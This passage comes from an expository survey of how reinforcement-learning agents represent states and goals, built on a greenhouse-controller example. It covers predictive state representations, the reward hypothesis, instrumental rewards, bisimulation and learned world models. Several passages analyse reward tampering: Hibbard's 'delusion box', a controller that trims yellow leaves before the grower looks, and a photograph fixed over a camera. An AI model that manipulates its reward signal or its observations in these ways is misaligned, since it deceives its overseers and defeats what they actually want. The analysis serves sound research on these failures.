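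Their example has five positions in a row and two actions. "Float" moves the system one position left or right with equal probability, but a move past either end leaves it where it is. "Reset" moves it to the right-hand end. The observation is 1 if the system resets when it is already at the right-hand end, and 0 otherwise. Two tests are enough to summarise any history that begins with a reset.

| Floats since the last reset | Reset, see 1 | Float, see 0, reset, see 1 |
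|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

The first test isn't enough alone. Its prediction is 0.5 after either one or two floats, but another float leaves it at 0.5 in the first case and lowers it to 0.375 in the second. The second test distinguishes the two cases. A record of any fixed number of recent steps wouldn't be enough either, because a record containing only floats doesn't show how many came before it.

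Updating this pair of predictions requires a nonlinear rule. Littman and colleagues focus on linear PSRs, in which the prediction for every test is a weighted sum of the predictions for the chosen ones. They prove that a linear PSR never needs more tests than the smallest equivalent POMDP has states. For the floating system, their procedure finds five tests, one for each position. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) derives the exact number from a table with a row for every history and a column for every test. A linear PSR needs as many tests as the table has linearly independent columns.

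*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a PSR needs only actions and observations, whereas a belief needs a list of hidden states. In the last section, the controller assigned rot a 98% probability both in a bed with rotted roots and in one that lacked iron. The test "replace the plants, then see yellow leaves" has a different probability in the two beds, so a PSR that included this test could distinguish them without representing iron.

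But predictions can also omit something the grower cares about. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) relates predictions to beliefs by the equation p(h) = b(h)U, where p(h) contains the predictions after history h and b(h) is the belief. Each row of the matrix U gives the probabilities of the chosen tests from one hidden state. Suppose the controller has a moisture probe but no camera, and the roots don't affect how fast the soil dries. For soil of a given moisture, the rows for healthy and rotted roots are then identical. Moving all the belief from "healthy" to "rotted" leaves the predictions unchanged, so any reward based on them is the same in both cases.

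With a camera, the rows differ, and the controller could infer the probability of rot from its prediction of yellow leaves, but it would need the same list of causes as before to do so.

### Searching for the states

Hutter also proposed keeping the MDP and having a program find its states. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) explains why histories must be grouped in some way. No history ever repeats, so an agent can't learn by counting what happened after each one. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009), a map Φ assigns a state to every history. The program compares maps by how well an MDP can model the sequence of states, actions and rewards each produces.

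In the example of soil that passes from wet to damp to dry, such a search could find a map that separates wet soil from damp. A map that uses only the latest probe reading merges the two, because both read as moist. Adding the latest action separates them, because soil that is moist after watering is wet and soil that is moist after waiting is damp. An MDP fits the resulting sequence of states perfectly. A controller that found this map could earn 9.05 from wet soil instead of 8.14, without being told that damp soil behaves differently.

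However, Hutter specifies that the rewards must stay unchanged, because the agent's goal is to maximise them. The search therefore has the same limit as Keramati and Brunskill's algorithm. It can find the distinctions that matter for a given reward, but it may discard those the grower would need to write a better reward.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, also doubt that reward is enough to guide an agent that has to construct its own states. They propose a second principle, "coherence" between the agent and its environment, but have so far only sketched the theory.

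### Goals as preferences over histories

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out which goals a reward can express without environment states. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over finite histories. For example, the grower might prefer a guaranteed record of moist soil and green leaves to an equal chance of two other records. Such preferences must satisfy five axioms to amount to maximising a sum of rewards, each of which depends only on the latest action and observation.

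| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two distributions A and B, the designer prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of C to both A and B doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
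| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before A and B multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step |

The first four are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function u over histories, where the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible histories. One could then define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step raises u, but the reward might depend on the whole history.

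The fifth axiom removes this dependence. If t is one step, consisting of an observation and an action, and t·A is A with t placed before it, the axiom requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

with γ(t) between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a reward r such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

Because γ can vary from step to step, the result covers discounted rewards, average rewards and tasks that end.

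The robot that fetches coffee violates the fifth axiom if its observations show only its position. Let t be the step of collecting coffee, A a history that reaches the office, and B one that doesn't. Without coffee, A and B are equally good, but if t comes first, A is worth 1 more than B. No value of γ(t) can scale a difference of 0 to 1. If the observations also show whether the robot is carrying coffee, a reward on the single step of arriving at the office with it is enough to express the goal. The designer's choice of observations therefore limits which goals can be expressed, much as the choice of states did.

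Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan explain that the completeness axiom also rules out goals with values that can't be compared, as some philosophers believe of happiness and justice, and that independence rules out some ways of avoiding risk. The grower has a simpler problem, even if her preferences satisfy every axiom. Two beds with the same record of actions and observations must have the same utility, even when only one has healthy roots.

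### Is a reward signal only a proxy?

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, acknowledges that defining the goal over what the agent perceives keeps it well defined even if the agent replaces its whole model of the world, since the set of possible observation sequences stays the same. He still finds this unsatisfactory because the agent's builders care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal. He would rather define the goal over the states of a model and translate it when the model changes.

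Hibbard has the same worry and illustrates it with Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. Suppose the highest possible reward is 1 per step, and the agent can expect r per step without the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step, while not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). If r is 0.8, using the box is the better choice whenever P exceeds about 0.83. If the box exists, exploration can raise P above that level.

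Hibbard's solution has two steps. The agent first infers the most probable model q of its environment from its history h. It then calculates utility from the model's internal variables, averaged over what they might have been:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z), summed over every z

where z is a possible history of those variables and u_q assigns utilities within the model. He compares this to how he thinks about his dogs. They are out of his sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief rather than from anything he can see.

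In Hibbard's first worked example, the environment has three on/off variables, and the agent observes two of them. The agent earns 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can overwrite both observations, but Hibbard shows that it won't. The variables follow a pattern that has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, so the agent needs accurate observations to keep track of the third variable. He notes that this reason for leaving the observations intact disappears in a deterministic environment, because an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs them. He says that he supports his case with examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

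The designer has to write this goal before the agent has learned its model. In the example, she describes the target as "the variable that neither observation shows" and relies on this description matching exactly one variable in the model. The grower would have to describe healthy roots, perhaps with photographs, and her description might match nothing in the learned model, or the wrong thing. Hibbard accepts that the method is impossible for a designer who knows nothing about the environment, but thinks people know enough about the physical world to make it work. Describing only what she cares about is also easier for the grower than listing every state.

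Hibbard's utility is still a function of the agent's history, because the agent infers both the model and its variables from that history. So he and the supporters of reward agree that a goal can depend on actions and observations. But his utility can use the whole history to estimate something unobserved, whereas AIXI's uses only the reward in each observation.

A good reply to de Blanc and Hibbard is that anything in the world can produce a reward signal, including a person. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to "objective goals", where the preferences belong to a designer with her own observations. The grower could dig up a root, look at it and press a button. The reward would then depend on the roots even though neither the controller's observations nor its model includes them. The signal needn't arrive at every step. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen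 and colleagues study agents that can't always observe their rewards and may have to ask a human for them.

The reply is right about which goals a reward can express. A person can reward anything she can recognise, even if she couldn't define it. But she has to look and recognise what she sees, so her own distinctions replace the designer's list. The reply doesn't answer the worry about manipulation. A controller that maximises button presses does equally well if it gets them by trimming yellow leaves before she looks.

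### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, looks for goals that are about the world rather than a signal, but an agent could still learn to achieve. Her first example is a woman in Dominica who donates to prevent malaria in Africa. The donor cares about a person she may never see, but somebody could check whether that person is alive.

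Attaching rewards to the hidden states of a POMDP doesn't guarantee this. Kosoy describes an agent that starts in a state with a reward of 0.5. It has two actions, one of which always leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with a reward of 0, but it doesn't know which is which. No mistake is permanent, since the agent can switch actions at any time, but it can't learn anything because every state produces the same observation.

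With γ = 0.9, an agent that knew the right action would earn 0.5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5. If both possibilities are equally likely, an agent that doesn't know expects 0.5 per step whatever it does, for a total of 5. Experience never reduces this gap, because the designer has given different rewards to two states that no experiment could distinguish. Kosoy compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world would be exactly the same without it.

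She therefore defines states by their observable consequences. An "instrumental state" specifies, for each action, the probability of each observation and the instrumental state that would follow. It is in effect a set of predictions for every test an agent could perform. Two conditions of the world are the same instrumental state if every policy would produce the same distribution of histories from both. Any state of any POMDP corresponds to an instrumental state, so a reward on instrumental states also applies to models nobody has thought of yet.

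The reward has to be an affine function of the instrumental state, which means that

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p R(μ) + (1 − p) R(ν)

for any two instrumental states μ and ν and any probability p. The left side is the reward for a state that behaves like a mixture of the two, and the right side is the average reward.

To see why, suppose the grower can sow a seed once, in sun or in shade, and then see whether it sprouts. In one box, half the seeds would sprout anywhere and half nowhere. In another, half would sprout only in sun and half only in shade. A random seed from either box has a 0.5 chance of sprouting wherever she sows it, so no experiment can distinguish the boxes. A reward of 1 for seeds that would do the same in both places, and 0 for the rest, averages 1 for the first box and 0 for the second. The affine condition excludes this reward, which depends on a difference that nobody could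 detect.

The reward must also be continuous, which loosely means that events in the very distant future can make only a small difference to it. A reward of 1 if the plants never die and 0 otherwise isn't continuous, because a bed whose plants die after a million steps behaves, up to that point, just like one whose plants never die.

Kosoy proves that for every reward between 0 and 1 that meets these conditions, there is an experiment that estimates it. The experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually, with a rule that turns the resulting record into a score between −2 and 2. A single score may be far from the reward for the state in which the experiment began, but the average score equals it. For example, if the reward for a seed is the average of its chances of sprouting in sun and in shade, the grower can toss a coin to decide where to sow it, then score 1 if it sprouts and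 0 if it doesn't. Conversely, any such experiment with a bounded score defines a continuous affine reward.

An experiment may destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants a closed box to contain paperclips. It can pull levers that move machinery to bend scrap metal, while mice run around causing damage. The sounds from the box only hint at what is happening. The agent can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery move wildly and ruins the paperclips. It therefore has to experiment with the levers, look occasionally, and keep the shutter closed most of the time. Similarly, a controller could learn how watering affects roots by digging up a few plants and leaving the rest alone.

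The reward can be unknown even when the agent sees every state in its model. Kosoy's example is a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell gold from silver, but doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs the balls. She proves that when states are fully observed, as they are here, an agent can learn well enough that its average loss, compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start, shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. This requires that no mistake does permanent damage and that the expected length of the experiments is bounded. She left the case of hidden states for later work.

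Instrumental rewards don't remove every reason to tamper with observations. Suppose the controller permanently fixes a photograph of healthy roots in front of its only camera. If every later experiment gives the results it would give in a healthy bed, the controller's bed and the healthy bed are the same instrumental state and have the same reward. If the controller could still remove the photograph, the designer could avoid this problem by defining the reward through an experiment in which the controller removes it before looking.

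Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on the history as well as the instrumental state, which could take into account that the controller put the photograph there. But every policy is optimal for some reward of this kind, so we can't tell whether an agent's goal is sensible from the fact that it maximises one.

### Goals that outlive the agent

An agent that no longer exists can't perform experiments. Kosoy gives the example of a robot bodyguard that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its own body. The robot should sometimes do this, but only if the person is likely to survive as a result.

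Her model assumes that actions and observations continue forever. One could represent death by a special observation that the agent receives at every later step. But then all conditions of the world after its death have the same observable consequences, so they are one instrumental state with one reward. The robot's reward is therefore the same whether the person escapes or dies. The grower would have the same difficulty if she switched the controller off for the winter and wanted it to leave the bed in a condition that keeps the plants alive until spring.

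Kosoy discusses several ways around this. One is to suppose that the agent becomes a "ghost", which still receives observations but can't affect anything. For example, an agent that watches a room through a camera might predict what the video would show after its own shutdown. She considers this approach fragile and unlikely to guarantee reasonable behaviour. Another is to allow many states after death, with different rewards but the same observation. This makes the goal easy to write, but gives up the guarantee that the agent can learn to achieve it.

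Kosoy's preferred approach adds an adviser who can take over some decisions and knows which irreversible steps are acceptable. Rewards after the agent's death could then be arbitrary, while rewards during its life would still depend only on instrumental states. She thinks an agent could plausibly learn under these conditions, but she didn't prove it. If the adviser would shut the agent down, the agent would help with the shutdown. In the greenhouse, the adviser could be the grower, who has seen which beds survived earlier winters.

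## State abstraction: merging states that are already given

Two conditions of the world are the same instrumental state, in Kosoy's sense, when no experiment could tell them apart. Engineers usually want to merge much more than that, because most of the differences an agent could detect don't matter for its task. A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state on a given list to a state on a shorter list. Researchers call the original states ground states and the new ones abstract states.

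Abel gives the example of an agent that has to reach the far end of an empty hallway. If the hallway is 5 squares wide and 20 long, there are 100 ground states. The agent's sideways position doesn't matter, so φ can keep only its distance along the hallway, which leaves 20 abstract states.

To plan with the shorter list, the designer needs rewards and transition probabilities for it. Abel gives each ground state s a weight w(s), so that the weights within each abstract state add up to 1, and then takes averages:

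R_φ(C, a) = Σ w(s) R(s, a), summed over every s in C

T_φ(C′ | C, a) = Σ w(s) T(s′ | s, a), summed over every s in C and every s′ in C′

Here C and C′ are abstract states. When wet and damp soil were merged into a single moist state, two gardeners' records gave different estimates of how often moist soil dries because the weights differed. One gardener's records weighted wet and damp soil equally, while her more skilful colleague's put all the weight on wet soil. A designer therefore needs a test for which states she can merge without the weights resulting in a bad policy.

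### Five tests

In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman organised earlier proposals into five such tests. Most of them use Q-values. Qπ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following policy π, and Q∗(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman, 2006) summarises the results. The table's last column concerns Q-learning, a standard algorithm that revises its estimate of an action's value after each step.

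| What merged states must have in common | Is the best plan in the merged model optimal in the original? | Does Q-learning lead to an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and probabilities of moving into each merged state | yes | yes |
| Qπ for every action and every policy | yes | yes |
| Q∗ for every action | yes | yes |
| The best action and its value | yes | yes, though its estimates may never settle |
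| The best action | not always | not always |

Each test is looser than the one above it. An abstraction that passes one test also passes all those below it, so a designer who uses a looser test can merge more states.

Walsh and colleagues show the difference with a small grid. Besides the agent's two coordinates, the state includes a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. The agent can raise the colour, for a penalty that depends on the current colour, or raise the counter, for a fixed penalty. Neither is ever worth doing. If merged states must have the same Q∗ for every action, the designer can drop the counter but has to keep the colour, because the Q∗ of raising the colour depends on it. If merged states need only the same best action and the same value for it, the two coordinates are enough. If they need only the same best action, one coordinate is enough, but planning with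 that coordinate alone gives the wrong policy.

The original greenhouse shows why agreement on the best action isn't enough to justify merging states. The best action is to water whether the soil is dry or moist, so the loosest test allows a single abstract state. In the merged model, watering and waiting both lead back to that state, but watering earns 0.2 less reward, so the best plan is never to water. In the original greenhouse, starting from moist soil, that plan is worth 1.82, compared with 8 for watering at every step.

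The single state can still represent the best policy, which is "water". Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search directly among policies may still work with such an abstraction. In the greenhouse, trying both policies and comparing the actual rewards would be enough to find the better one.

### Merging healthy and rotted roots

The strictest of the five tests is closely related to bisimulation, a standard way to define when two systems behave alike. A partition of the states is a bisimulation if any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same class meet two conditions for every action a:

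R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a), summed over every s′ in C, for every class C

The two states can lead to different ground states, as long as they have the same total probability of leading into each class. The averages are then the same whatever the weights. Wet and damp soil don't meet this condition if dry soil has its own class, because waiting turns wet soil into moist soil and damp soil into dry soil.

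In the four-state greenhouse, which includes root health, suppose the designer rewards moist soil and penalizes watering but doesn't mention roots. Moist soil then earns the same reward and has the same chance of being dry at the next step whether the roots are healthy or rotted. The same goes for dry soil. States that differ only in root health therefore pass the test, so the coarsest bisimulation has two classes, dry and moist, and merging the states in each class gives the original greenhouse.

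The grower's real goal rewards moist soil only if the roots are healthy. Waiting on moist soil then earns 1 with healthy roots and 0 with rotted ones, so these two states cannot be merged. The two dry states earn the same immediate rewards, but watering leads to moist soil with healthy roots from one and with rotted roots from the other. Since those moist states are now in separate classes, the dry states cannot be merged either.

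| What the reward depends on, besides watering | Classes in the coarsest bisimulation |
|---|---|
| Moist soil | dry; moist |
| Moist soil with healthy roots | dry with healthy roots; moist with healthy roots; rotted roots |

Under the real goal, the dry and moist states with rotted roots can share a class, because the roots never recover and, whatever the moisture, waiting earns 0 and watering earns −0.2. Changing only the reward therefore gives a different abstraction of the same ground states with the same transition probabilities.

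If the reward depends only on moisture, merging states that differ only in root health loses no value under that reward. The controller still waters at every step and still achieves a value of 8. But the grower still gets only 3.26, and the test can't detect this because it takes the ground states and the reward as inputs. It identifies which distinctions matter for a given reward, so it treats root health as irrelevant when the reward wrongly omits it.

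Merging can also remove a safeguard. The side-effect penalties described earlier could discourage watering moist soil even when the reward ignored roots, provided that the states recorded root health. If the designer merges the states before adding the penalty, they no longer record root health, so the penalty cannot protect it. If the grower later realises what her goal left out, she has to go back to the ground states to correct the goal.

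### States that are almost the same

A tiny change in transition probabilities can break exact bisimulation. Suppose rotted roots absorb slightly less water, so that moist soil left alone dries with probability 0.49 instead of 0.5. Under the moisture reward, healthy and rotted roots now fail the test, although the difference hardly matters.

To deal with this, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between states. Bisimilar states are at distance 0, and a small change to the rewards or probabilities of two such states leaves them close together. In a common form, the distance satisfies

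d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ [ |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + γ W(s₁, s₂, a) ]

W compares where the two states lead. It pairs the possible next states of one with those of the other, according to their probabilities, to minimize the average distance within pairs. Since the distance between two states depends on distances between their successors, the definition is recursive, like the Bellman equation. The optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them.

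In the altered greenhouse with γ = 0.9, the distance between healthy and rotted roots in moist soil is about 0.11, compared with about 1.82 between dry and moist soil with healthy roots. A designer who merged states less than 0.2 apart would again have only two states, "dry" and "moist". Later researchers adapted these metrics to much larger state spaces, and some used them as training objectives for neural networks.

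Merging states that aren't quite equivalent can make the policy worse, so it helps to know by how much. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, considered abstractions in which the Q∗ values of merged states differ by at most ε for every action. They proved that if an agent follows the best policy of the merged model, its loss in the original problem is at most

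2ε / (1 − γ)²

from any starting state.

The proof has three steps. The merged model's value for any action differs from the true Q∗ by at most ε / (1 − γ), because an error of up to ε can enter at every step and later errors are discounted. The model might overestimate one action by this much and underestimate a better one by the same amount, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε / (1 − γ) in value. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, so the total discounted loss is at most 2ε / (1 − γ)².

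With γ = 0.9, the bound is 200ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 10, so an ε of 0.01 guarantees a loss of at most 2, but at 0.05 the bound reaches 10 and no longer guarantees anything. Abel's thesis repeats this bound with the largest reward as an extra factor. The proof doesn't need this factor, and it makes no difference when the largest reward is 1. The thesis also reports that other researchers found a mistake in the proof of a related bound, for merging states with similar rewards and transitions, and replaced that bound with a tighter one. In experiments on several standard problems, raising ε always reduced the number of states and increased the loss, but at different rates in different problems.

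*On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* (2025) distinguishes bisimulation from the strictest of the five tests. Any abstraction that passes that test merges only bisimilar states, but the converse doesn't hold. For example, under the original moisture reward a designer could merge healthy and rotted roots in moist soil but not in dry soil. The merged states are bisimilar, but they lead to the two unmerged dry states with different probabilities, so the abstraction fails the test. The paper also gives what it describes as the first bounds on the loss from approximate bisimulation abstractions.

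All these bounds measure loss by the reward the designer supplied. In the greenhouse with the moisture reward, ε is 0, so the bounds guarantee zero loss even though the grower loses almost half of what she could have had.

### More tasks, and no known model

One response is to keep any distinction that might matter for another task. Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm that solves sample tasks and keeps every feature that was relevant to at least one of them. Similarly, *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2018) develops abstractions with guarantees that hold over a distribution of tasks.

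This would help the grower if one of the sample tasks were about root health, but if they were all about moisture, the algorithm would discard root health as before. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that the selected features may be insufficient if there are few samples or the new task is rare. Someone must still supply the ground features and a set of tasks that covers what people might want.

The tests also need information that a learner doesn't have at the start. In slides on their method, Jong and Stone list a person's prior knowledge and computation from a given model as the two traditional sources of abstractions. They point out that comparing states by their rewards and transitions requires the true model of the environment, and that discovering such structure is harder than learning a policy. They therefore suggest finding abstractions in easy problems and reusing them in hard ones.

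Another approach is to use statistical tests to choose an abstraction from limited data, as Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) do in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm balances the errors caused by merging states against the shortage of data caused by splitting them. It has a guarantee for finite amounts of data, but it chooses among candidates that somebody has already proposed.

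Abstraction is possible even without ground states. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends Hutter's work on grouping histories to abstractions that also merge actions. It bounds how much an agent can lose by treating the merged model as the true environment, even if no MDP underlies the histories. The designer doesn't have to list the world's states, but the loss is still measured by the given reward.

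### Building states from a goal

In the approaches described so far, the states are given first and the reward determines which of them to merge. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, reverse this order. In their theory, an agent has no list of states until it has a goal. They observe that a hungry person sorts objects by whether they are edible, while a cold person might sort the same objects by whether they give heat.

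Like Bowling and colleagues, they define a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories. All distributions the agent considers equally good form one "telic" state. If a gambler's only goal is a certain number of wins, for example, every way of playing with the same expected number of wins belongs to the same telic state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to make histories from a desired telic state more likely.

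Amir and colleagues tried the idea on records of rats that smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. Some odours signalled which well would give the reward, and another left the choice to the rat. At any time, one well gave a larger or quicker reward than the other. They assumed that each rat's goal was a weighted sum of three quantities: large rewards minus small ones, short delays minus long ones, and right pokes minus left ones. For each rat, they then found the weights that gave its record the highest score.

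The weights on size and speed were significantly higher than those for simulated rats that chose at random, but the weight on side was not. For one rat, reaction times were correlated with its telic state but not with how many trials it had completed. These results illustrate how the method could be used, but they are weak evidence that rats represent the world this way. The researchers chose the three quantities, so the method couldn't have shown that a rat cared about something else.

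Telic states reflect the goal but may not be enough for choosing the best actions. The two-state greenhouse had the opposite fault, since its states were too coarse to state the grower's goal. In the example of soil that goes from wet to damp to dry, suppose the goal ranks records by their number of moist readings minus 0.2 for each watering. Two beds start wet. In the first, the controller waits and then waters. In the second, it waters and then waits. Each record contains two moist readings and one watering, so both have the same telic state. But the first bed is now wet and should be left alone, while the second is damp and needs water. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that telic states needn't have the Markov property and may not be the best basis for action.

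They also admit that their approach "shifts the burden" from explaining where states come from to explaining where actions and observations come from, which it takes as given. They suggest that goals shape these too, and that evolution has tuned animals' senses to what matters for survival. That may be true of rats, but an engineer who builds a controller has to choose its sensors, and that choice determines which goals can be expressed in terms of its histories.

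### How people simplify a problem

People can plan a route through a crowded room without thinking about every piece of furniture. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that they choose what to ignore by weighing its usefulness against the effort of thinking about it. A simplified version of the task, or construal, c, is a subset of the task's cause-and-effect relationships. Its value is

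VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where π_c is the best plan in the simplified task, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real one, and C(c) is the number of relationships included.

In the greenhouse, one such relationship is that watering moist soil can rot the roots. Including it gains the grower nothing under the moisture reward, but under her real goal it raises what she gets from 3.26 to 6.28, so remembering rot is worthwhile if the effort takes away less than about 3 points.

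To test the theory, Ho and colleagues asked 161 people to move a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven movable obstacles. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. For each of the 128 subsets of obstacles, the researchers calculated the best plan and how well it would work in the real maze. They used these results to calculate the probability that a person should include each obstacle. People generally reported more awareness of obstacles with a high probability under the theory.

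Self-reports may be unreliable, so in another experiment 78 people had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze. Some important obstacles in these mazes were far from the best route, to separate the effect of importance from that of closeness. The theory again predicted the answers, and it still helped to predict them after accounting for the memories of 88 people who had only looked at the patterns and 80 who had followed a marked path without planning. These controls make it unlikely that the results came only from what people saw or where they moved.

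The results don't explain how people find a good simplification. Ho and colleagues say their exhaustive calculation isn't meant to describe a mental process. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) identify the paradox that working out exactly what one can ignore requires a simulation with everything included, which is more work than not simplifying at all.

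In their alternative, a person starts with only the moving object, the goal and any features common to every problem. The person imagines a step, looks at the scene just ahead, and adds an obstacle only if the imagined path runs into it. They may later forget obstacles that are no longer relevant. Chen and colleagues reanalysed two of the maze experiments, in which people had to uncover obstacles with a computer mouse. Their model's predictions correlated with what people uncovered at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the earlier theory. On a memory test the two models' correlations were similar, at 0.95 and 0.93.

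A further experiment distinguished the new model from the earlier theory more clearly. People predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles. The ball was sure to hit some obstacles that had no effect on which bucket it landed in, while others had a large effect but lay on only about half of the likely paths. People remembered the obstacles that had no effect better. The new model's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with memory, compared with −0.65 for the earlier theory's. So at least in this task, people seem to represent what their simulation encounters, whether or not it affects the result.

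This process requires a scene that the person can check, though not a complete model in the person's head. Chen and colleagues note that their displays were static, contained few relevant objects, and came with instructions identifying the object to follow. Both theories also take the goal as given. Ho and colleagues state that the simplified task has the same states, actions and utility function as the original, so people in their model can leave out a wall but can't change what counts as success.

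A person in the maze can discover a forgotten wall by imagining a path through it and looking at the screen. The grower can imagine watering every day and look at the bed, but rotted roots are underground, and she may see nothing on the surface that would lead her to add them to her plan.

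## Learned representations: states produced by training

A camera over the bed produces thousands of pixel values at every step, and hardly any image occurs twice. Designers therefore leave the choice of states to training. An encoder compresses each image into a short vector, and a second network usually combines this vector with the last action and the previous agent state, so that the new agent state can include information from earlier images. The policy receives only this learned representation.

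The network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs some task. Because a short vector can't hold everything in the image, training tends to keep the details that help most in reducing the loss and drop the rest. The designer no longer chooses the states directly but still influences them by choosing the loss.

Suppose each image shows the soil, the leaves and an aisle behind them where visitors walk past. The first visible sign of rotted roots is a few yellow specks on the leaves. The specks matter to the grower, but they do not affect the reward, which depends only on moisture and watering. The training loss largely determines whether the agent state records them.

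### Reconstructing the observation

One common loss requires a decoder to redraw the image from the agent state. Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a model of their environment and then practise inside it, combines this loss with two others. Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, derives the objective, which training tries to make as large as possible on average:

Σₜ [ ln p(oₜ | sₜ) + ln p(rₜ | sₜ) − KL( q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) ‖ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ) ]

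Here s is the agent state. The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well, and the second is high when the agent state predicts the reward well. The third term, a KL divergence, measures the gap between the state the network infers from the new image and the state it predicted before receiving that image. After training, the agent can generate sequences of states and rewards without acting, and use them to improve its policy.

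The first term covers the whole image, so the weight of a detail depends on how many pixels it fills. If visitors fill 800 pixels and the specks fill 8, and leaving out either causes a brightness error of 0.5 per pixel, the total squared errors are 200 and 2. A network with room for only one of them will encode the visitors. *S-RL Toolbox* (Raffin, Hill and colleagues, 2018) observed that such networks fail to reconstruct objects that are too small, even if the task depends on them.

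A designer can limit the reconstruction to part of the image. In *Segment to Focus* (2026), a model that had to reconstruct the whole image reproduced a distracting background video in fine detail. When the loss covered only a masked region containing the agent, the model reproduced the agent sharply and blurred the rest. A mask around the leaves could preserve the specks, but the grower would have to know that the leaves mattered.

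### Predicting only reward and value

MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and video games, encodes the current situation as a vector and, for each action it considers, predicts the reward and the next vector. From each vector it also predicts the situation's value and the action a search would choose, but it never reconstructs its input. Training runs the model forward several steps and compares these predictions with recorded rewards and the results of earlier searches.

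Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide a theory for models of this kind. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, they use the Bellman operator

T_π v(s) = E[ R(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

which is the expected reward plus the discounted v of the next state when π chooses the action. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same T_π v for every policy and function in those sets.

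A false model of the four-state greenhouse might assume that roots never rot. Under the moisture reward, it is value equivalent to the true model for every policy and every function that depends only on moisture. Adding a function that is 1 for healthy roots and 0 for rotted ones breaks this equivalence, because watering when the soil is moist and the roots are healthy then gives 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.61 in the true model and 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.70 in the false one.

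Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions never enlarges the set of equivalent models, and that enough of them rule out every model except the true one. In the greenhouse, the policies "always water" and "always wait" would suffice, together with four functions that each mark a single state. But writing those functions requires already having the four states. MuZero learns value only for the reward it receives, so nothing in its loss favours keeping the specks.

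He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well such a model predicts the results of unfamiliar behaviour. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the video game Breakout. Each agent's model predicted its own behaviour accurately over short horizons, but the errors grew as the horizon increased to 10 steps, or 5 in Breakout. The models were also less accurate for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made large errors when predicting the results of the better policies the same agents learned later.

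He and colleagues then used the learned model to plan by search, without the agent's learned value estimates. In one version they also removed the learned policy, which normally guides the search towards familiar actions. In that version, planning worked to some extent for the pole but failed completely for the spacecraft and in Breakout. When they kept the policy, planning improved on the policy alone for the pole and the spacecraft, but not in Breakout.

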